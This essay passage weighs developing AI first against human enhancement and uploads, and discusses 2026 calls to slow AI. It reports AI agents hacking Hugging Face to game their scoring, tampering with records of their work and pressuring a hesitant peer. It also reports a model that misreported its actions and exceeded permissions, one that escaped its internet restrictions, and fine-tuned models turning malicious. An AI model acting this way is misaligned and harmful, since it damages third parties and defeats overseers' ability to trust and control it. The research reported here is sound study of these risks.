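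Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that proved impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task, but at least one refused because it judged the plan malicious.

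The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they tried to tamper with records of their own work. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both statements support Davidson's view that AI is less prone to malice than people are. But it made little difference to Hugging Face whether the intruders were malicious or just determined to pass a test.

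The incident counts against his claim that companies will reward good behaviour much more consistently than human life does. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. In late May, one of its teams also saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious this was. Although the company could read the agents' reasoning, it took weeks to understand what they were doing.

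The incident also fits Davidson's reservation about automated tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They had also misunderstood the scoring. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's program did not make, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Most of the activity came from one internal model, so it is also some of the best evidence about how hundreds of copies of one mind might work together. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, much like Sotala's superorganism.

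The agents also took on one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports a similar pattern in its own experiments, where teams of AI agents found more effective solutions than single agents but behaved less ethically. A panel that tested one copy of an upload might therefore learn little about how a thousand copies would behave together.

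There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

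Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the model was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute had already found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. So we can't assume that models will become better aligned as they become more capable.

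The decision is also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a product launch over it. Monitoring seems to have improved as well. On 20 September a different model got around its internet restrictions during training, and Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes. Staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An upload running at 100 times human speed would have experienced that delay as more than ten days.

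A company would find it much harder to shelve an upload who failed her tests than an AI model that failed. Withholding an AI model costs its maker money, but switching off an upload might amount to killing her, and keeping her running without letting her do anything would be imprisonment. Her makers would therefore have a moral reason to give her another chance, as well as the commercial reason an AI company has.

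### AI that repairs other AI

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging about alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude try to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each fault, several Claude agents read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to retrain a small model and checked the results, making repeated attempts for up to two days.

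They measured success as the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For example, a method that raises a model's honesty from 40% of test cases to 91% closes 85% of the gap, but the model still lies in 9% of cases. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

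On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers. This comparison understates how well the humans did. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

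A second experiment is more relevant to superintelligence, because somebody will eventually have to align a mind more capable than any of its teachers. Anthropic had a weaker Claude model repair an early version of a stronger one that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours the weaker model had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at a related problem, training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

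If this continues to work, each generation of AI could help align the next. The main danger is that the AIs helping might themselves be badly aligned. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them. Anthropic did not test whether the repairs would last through long further training on other tasks. This gap is important because that kind of training seems to have reinforced the cheating at OpenAI.

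Repairing an upload this way would treat copies of a person as disposable, as Sotala's method of testing altered copies would.

### How an AI could become cruel

The July agents seemed indifferent to the people they harmed, and many writers expect a misaligned superintelligence to be indifferent too. Training experiments suggest that an AI could also be malicious.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a narrow set of examples, all of them programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

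In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious versions behave better. The likely explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text how many kinds of characters talk, including villains, and the bad advice made it more likely to answer as a villain.

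In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four other models. After training on subtly harmful advice, the models gave malicious answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. Strengthening a single pattern in one model raised the rate to 62%, and the model began proposing cruel plans. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated such patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on them did.

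The effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. In this table, 0 means a behaviour became no more common and 1 means it became universal. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hostility to humans |
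|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Model size made no clear difference. Gemma-4 became much more deceptive but hardly more hostile, so a test for hostility alone would have missed most of the change. Qwen3.8 barely changed, though this may be because the training method could alter only part of the model, which has an unusual design. Domingues and colleagues criticise earlier studies for relying on a few questions and sometimes mistaking a loss of ability for malice. They trained each model only once on each set of examples, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

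These results weaken the argument that an AI would never be cruel because it did not evolve spite. An AI learns from text by and about spiteful people, and the wrong training can bring out that spite. In the earlier comparison of futures, AI was the better choice for people who give great weight to the worst outcome. That would no longer be true if malicious personas raised the chance of that outcome with AI from the invented figure of 0.5% to 2%, the same as for uploads.

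A malicious answer is still much weaker evidence than a malicious act. Some of the models' cruel plans came with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. In the noise-blasting experiment, only people who scored high on sadism would do a boring task for the chance to hurt someone. Researchers could test whether a fine-tuned model would similarly do extra work, or accept a lower score, to cause harm. If it wouldn't, its cruelty may be limited to what it says.

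The malice also seems easy to remove, at least in these models. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate it from the model trained on insecure code. They also found that rewarding models for cheating on real programming tasks made them more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Rewarding cheating is closer to what OpenAI did by accident, so companies may be more likely to produce a dishonest AI than a sadistic one.

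### From today's models to a superintelligence

A model with no chance of taking over the world gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour may come from good values or from a lack of opportunity. Today's tests can't fully separate the two. The July agents spent much of their effort working out how a program would evaluate them. A more capable model that did the same might behave well in every safety test because it detected that it was being tested.

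Even honest results from many tests cannot rule out rare disasters. If a model goes through 10,000 tests without a serious fault, its true fault rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A superintelligence that made a million decisions a day at that rate would commit about 300 serious faults daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real decisions, but no tester can give a model the kind of power a superintelligence would have.

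Bad behaviour today doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would behave badly either. The July agents ran with reduced safeguards on tasks that required them to break into software, and OpenAI has since changed how it trains and monitors its models. A superintelligence might also come from training methods that nobody has invented yet.

Uploads have no record of misconduct only because no one has been uploaded. If 1,200 copies of an ambitious person had been stuck on impossible tasks and could reach one another and the internet, some would probably have cheated too.

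## Whether to develop AI quickly or enhance humans first

Nobody can guarantee that an AI or an enhanced upload would behave well, and whichever arrives first will strongly influence how the other turns out, so the order matters. People who would rather develop AI than enhance humans often conflate the claim that AI should come first with the claim that it should be developed quickly. If a treaty delayed all advanced AI by ten years, AI would probably still arrive before uploads, so someone can consistently want AI to come first and to be developed slowly.

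### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares developing uploads first with developing AI first by the number of dangerous transitions humanity would have to survive. *Superintelligence 27*, part of the online guide to the book, summarises his reasoning. If uploads come first, somebody will probably build AI later, because an AI need not follow the layout of a human brain and could eventually become more powerful than any upload. Humanity would then have to survive both transitions. If AI comes first and goes well, uploads may still follow, but an aligned superintelligence could deal with any that caused trouble.

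Uploads therefore have to make things much safer to be worth the extra transition. Bostrom considers three reasons they might be a safer start than AI, and doubts each of them. The first is that we understand how human minds perform, but nobody knows how a modified upload would behave. The second is that uploads would inherit human values, but an emulation could be accurate enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to keep the original's values. The third is that uploads' abilities might grow more slowly, but it is not clear why they would.

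The case for uploads is stronger for the second transition, from uploads to AI. Many fast uploads would already exist when AI arrived, so the AI would not be so far ahead of everyone else. A mind should be easier to control when it is only slightly more capable than its controllers. The group that first developed uploads might also have enough of a lead to build AI without rushing, although this would give one group a great deal of power. Bostrom concludes that uploads would probably reduce the risk of the second transition, but that their effect on the total risk is unclear.

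An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of getting through the arrival of uploads safely and then, with their help, a 70% chance of getting through the arrival of AI. The chance of surviving both is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

If developing AI first has a 50% chance of a safe outcome, developing uploads first is slightly better. But uploads bring their own risk, and to make up for it they have to raise the chance that AI arrives safely from 50% to at least 62.5%. If they raised it only to 60%, the overall chance of a safe outcome would be 48%, and AI first would be the better choice.

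In Bostrom's analysis, the case for promoting emulation is also stronger if uploads and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. If AI is decades ahead, extra money for brain scanning will probably not change which arrives first.

### Eth's case for uploads first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AI would follow uploads and that its arrival would be the greater danger. He still prefers uploads first because a team of intelligent and ethical people, uploaded and sped up, could then build the AI and spend far longer on making it safe than any ordinary team. If they failed, he argues, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed.

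Eth expects the arrival of uploads to be fairly mild because the world already contains billions of minds of human-level intelligence, and none has taken it over. He also thinks the brain's messy structure would keep an upload from improving itself quickly, so people could stop a dangerous one in time. These arguments are reasonable for one upload running at human speed, but less reassuring for a thousand copies running at a hundred times that speed.

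Uploads could also help teach an AI what people value. Companies already train AI partly on people's judgements of its answers, and fast uploads could supply many more. At Hanson's estimate of about 1,000 times human speed, an upload could give a year's worth of feedback in under nine hours. But after a calendar year of this work, it would have lived for about a thousand years and might no longer judge things as we do.

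It is doubtful that the uploads would be as ethical as Eth's argument requires. He expects the first ones to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. He admits that this might not last in the economy Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson thinks the typical upload there would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, which would help with AI. But Eth notes that firms in such a competitive economy might see safety precautions as a luxury. Uploads under that pressure might release an AI that a slower, less able team would have held back.

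A more cautious plan is to enhance the uploads only slightly, then stop and let them work on AI while their values are still close to ours. Everyone able to modify uploads would have to stop at the same point, so this plan needs a way to prevent a race to upgrade them further.

### Partial success and brain-inspired AI

Eth's recommendation is conditional on emulation work not making brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first. Such AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any person, and both Eth and Bostrom consider it the most dangerous kind. Eth plots safety against similarity to a brain as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, it first gets less safe, because its workings are messier and harder to align. Safety rises again only near an exact copy, which has compassion and other human values built in.

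Critics of emulation research think it would probably get stuck at the bottom of that curve. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Researchers cannot go from no emulation to a complete one in a single step. For years they would have partial results, such as accurate models of single neurons or of how connections change with learning.
2. A partial result that brings a powerful upload much closer would also help somebody build a powerful AI.
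3. AI companies are better equipped than brain scientists to exploit such results, and would use them first.

On this view, solving 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and only solving all of it does good. Some investors are already interested in partial results. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

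Emulation teams that did not know how certain neurons learn would also be tempted to train an artificial network to do the same job. But training a network to be useful is much easier than making it work like a particular person's brain, so each network added this way would make the emulation more capable without making it more human.

One reply to the critics is that, by their own impression, few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, although they attribute this to how little of the brain anyone can emulate. Some supporters of uploading would fund better scanning but not better models of neurons, since a wiring diagram alone seems less useful to AI developers. That might help, but developers could also train networks to imitate recorded brain activity. We should expect people to try this, since programmers used the male fly's connectome to play video games within days of its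 publication.

The critics' argument makes a large difference to the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all emulation efforts lead to brain-inspired AI instead of uploads, and that such AI has only a 0.3 chance of a good outcome. The overall chance is then

0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.43,

which is worse than the 0.50 for AI first. With these figures, emulation is worth attempting only if fewer than about 23% of efforts end in brain-inspired AI.

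This assumes that every effort changes what arrives first, but many would not, because ordinary AI would arrive first anyway. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from ordinary AI arriving first to uploads arriving first raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.06 percentage points. Moving one point from ordinary AI to brain-inspired AI lowers it by 0.2 points. To raise the chance of a good outcome overall, an emulation programme would have to be more than three times as likely to cause the first change as the second.

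The gap between 0.3 and 0.5 may be too wide, though. Eth compared brain-inspired AI with AI that programmers would build from the ground up, but today's leading systems are trained networks, which are also messy. If brain-inspired AI had a 0.45 chance of going well, the result would be 0.505, and the two orders would be about equally good even if half of all efforts failed.

Eth's own solution is to develop tiny probes that record what happens inside synapses in a living brain. He thinks uploading a person requires this much detail, whereas brain-inspired AI may not. The probes would speed up both uploading and brain-inspired AI, but he expects the two to arrive close together, so even a small advantage could put uploads first. That would not help if ordinary AI is now well ahead of both.

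### Reasons to want AI first

One reason to develop AI first is that its makers can choose which values to train into it, whereas an upload inherits the original person's faults. But this advantage is limited until companies can train values reliably. OpenAI, for example, accidentally rewarded cheating.

Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that only an aligned AI could restrain enhanced uploads. If he is right, an aligned AI has to come before enhanced uploads. An unaligned AI would protect nobody from uploads or from itself, so if hurrying makes alignment less likely, his argument is a reason to develop AI slowly.

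Enhancement is also slow. Uploads are probably decades away, and some biological methods would take nearly as long to have an effect. People born through embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos according to their genes, would need twenty years or more to grow up and train. Enhanced people therefore cannot help with AI unless its development is delayed, and whether to delay it is a separate question.

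### Whether more intelligent people would build AI sooner

Human intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by any method, with or without uploading. A common objection is that some of the resulting geniuses would work for AI companies, so dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, accepts that this could happen but argues that amplification would still make extinction by AI less likely. He works on amplification and published his reasoning partly to invite counterarguments.

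His shortest argument is the reversal test, a way of checking for bias towards the status quo that comes from earlier work by Bostrom. It has three steps:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He acknowledges that this is not really a proof. The first step is the weak one. Less intelligence would clearly make it harder to deal with pandemics or asteroids, but the argument is about AI, and people who were not clever enough to build a superintelligence could not die because of one. If people were only slightly less intelligent, they might face the same danger a few decades later.

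So we need to know whether intelligence amplification speeds up safety work more than it speeds up AI work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that at the present rate dangerous AI is 20 years away and a reliable way of aligning it is 30 years away. If amplification doubles the speed of both kinds of work, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the alignment method in 15, which is still too late. For the method to arrive first, amplification must speed up safety work more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up AI work.

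Benson-Tilsen expects such a difference because only a narrow range of outcomes is good, so bringing one about takes more understanding than causing a bad one. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing exactly where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build a powerful AI can also fail many times and learn from each failure, while people trying to align the first superintelligence may get only one attempt. They would then have to work out the answer in advance, which depends more on intelligence than trial and error does.

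This is plausible, but some safety work depends less on foresight. Anthropic's agents reduced faults in small AI models by trying one method after another, much as developers do to make models more capable. Foresight matters most for faults that appear only once an AI is too powerful to correct.

He also doubts that brighter researchers would simply build AI faster. They might see the danger more clearly and stop. If many obviously smarter people outside the companies all said AI was deadly, those inside would find it harder to carry on. If amplified scientists were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to gamble on AI.

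Insight alone may not stop researchers from building dangerous AI. Many people at AI companies already say that the technology could escape control, but they keep working on it, partly because they expect their rivals to continue even if they stop. A more intelligent researcher in the same position might understand the danger better and still see no advantage in stopping alone. Benson-Tilsen replies to such objections that a society that turns ability into danger has a serious problem, and that solving it also takes brainpower. That may be true, but the danger could arrive before society solves the problem.

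His argument fits moderately enhanced people much better than uploads. He thinks amplification would help if it were widely available, because a more capable majority could still restrain a reckless minority. But a majority could not restrain a single upload who had enhanced herself far enough beyond everyone else.

According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky now suggests amplifying human intelligence as a way out, perhaps the main one, if the world can first delay AI for some time. The hope is that much more intelligent people could solve alignment during the delay. In 2008 he leaned towards designing a safe AI instead.

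### What people alive now would gain from speed

The most direct argument for developing AI quickly is that a safe superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill people. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom accepts that anyone who considers only the interests of people now alive has a reason to favour speed.

The standard case for delay is that these deaths, though terrible, matter less than the immense number of future lives that extinction would prevent. A delay would only postpone those lives, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait.

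A critic of this argument, writing for people who share its concern for the far future, says it fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could end civilisation altogether, whereas an AI that killed everyone might go on to build an enormous civilisation of its own. A utilitarian who cares impartially about happiness should count the happiness of the minds in that civilisation. The critic thinks that people who treat our replacement by AI as the loss of nearly all future value are favouring their own species. Human extinction would be dreadful for the people it killed, but they are also the people who would gain from early AI. The critic therefore thinks they could reasonably want speed if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and delay if they put it above about 50%.

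One reply is that the AIs might feel nothing, as Baum feared of uploads, or might care only about things that have no value. The critic answers that their civilisation might just as well contain more happiness than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But wrongly delaying AI would be a less serious mistake than wrongly letting it replace us, because we could still build it if we later learned that its minds would have wonderful lives, whereas our replacement would be permanent. Other people simply care whether humanity continues, and being impartial between species does not require them to stop caring.

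Even if the critic is right about AI civilisations, the argument supports moving quickly but doesn't support putting either AI or human enhancement first. Uploads could be happy too, and we have more reason to expect them to be conscious.

For people alive now, the size of the risk matters less than how much a delay would reduce it. Suppose that a good outcome gives everyone still living a very long life and a bad one kills them all. Call the risk of the bad outcome *r*₁ without a delay and *r*₂ after a delay of *d* years. If 0.75% of people die each year, the delay is good for the average person when

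0.9925^*d* × (1 − *r*₂) > 1 − *r*₁.

If the risk without a delay is 15%, a one-year delay must bring it below about 14.4% to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay must bring it below about 8.4%. So even someone who puts the risk at 15% and cares only about people now alive should accept a one-year delay that reduces the risk by one percentage point.

Old people have more reason to hurry. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within a year would want a one-year delay only if it cut the risk from 15% to below about 10.5%. But *Superintelligence 27* points out that people with a reasonable chance of living much longer by other means should be more careful about trading safety for speed. Preserving the brains of the dying for later emulation would also weaken the case for hurrying, if anyone could show that it worked.

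Waiting also leaves time for other disasters. Bostrom thinks the yearly risk from these is low compared with the risk from AI, but the guide reports an argument against him. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something seems to prevent nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. This obstacle is unlikely to be a superintelligence that destroys its makers and then spreads, because we would see that too. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it may be something we would meet before AI. The argument gives only a weak reason to hurry, because the obstacle could be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, and because an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet.

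### The calls to slow AI in 2026

Mostly outsiders asked for a slowdown until July 2026, when people inside the AI companies began to ask for the means to bring one about. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

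The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed some minds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leading supporter of faster AI who was shaken by the attack. He said afterwards that companies might have to control the pace so that society could prepare.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the clearest example of wanting AI but not wanting it fast. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he is well aware of the harm a delay can do. In September he nevertheless argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned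 as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the calculation above, a two-year delay would benefit people now alive if it lowered a 15% risk to about 13.7% or less. If Amodei is even roughly right about how much the extra time could reduce the risk, concern for people now alive is a reason to slow down.

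In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. But he suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. A model from his research group, the AI Futures Project, predicts that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The prediction is very uncertain, but it suggests that a strict-sounding rule can have little effect. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. He argues that the US lead over China is too short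 for a domestic slowdown to provide enough time.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out such a plan, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not expect to prevent it for ever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). So Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect superintelligence and want to delay it, but they disagree by years about how long the delay should be.

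Governments have been less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

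The competitive argument is a serious reason for a country not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a joint slowdown, which would leave each country about where it was relative to the other. Each country would, however, need a way to check that the other was complying. An agreement not to enhance uploads would also require this, and cheating on it might be harder to detect, because speeding up or copying an upload requires no new research.

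### A moratorium, and what to do during it

Some people would prefer a moratorium on both kinds of superintelligence for now, but would choose uploads over an AI trained by present methods. One of them would fund research on uploading while campaigning for the moratorium. Another thinks that uploads arriving first might gain us only a few years, and wants no superintelligence of any kind until there is global agreement to go ahead and the public has accepted whatever risk remains.

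A moratorium helps only if something improves before it ends. Amodei hopes safety researchers will use the time, and Yudkowsky now recommends using it to enhance human intelligence. But enhancement needs much more time than most current proposals would provide. A child born in 2027 will be 13 in 2040, so even the delay in *AI 2040* would end before anyone now being born could do much alignment research. Enhancing humans first would require either a moratorium of at least about 25 years or a technique that works on adults.

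A moratorium is hard to sustain for that long. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks it (another invented figure), it has about an 82% chance of lasting 10 years and a 60% chance of lasting 25. It might also become harder to enforce over time. Bostrom argues that better hardware lets developers build AI with less understanding and gives small projects a better chance, and he expects small projects to be less careful. Unless the moratorium also slowed hardware progress, an AI built in secret in the twentieth year could become powerful more suddenly than one built today, and its developers would already have shown that they were willing to ignore the rules.
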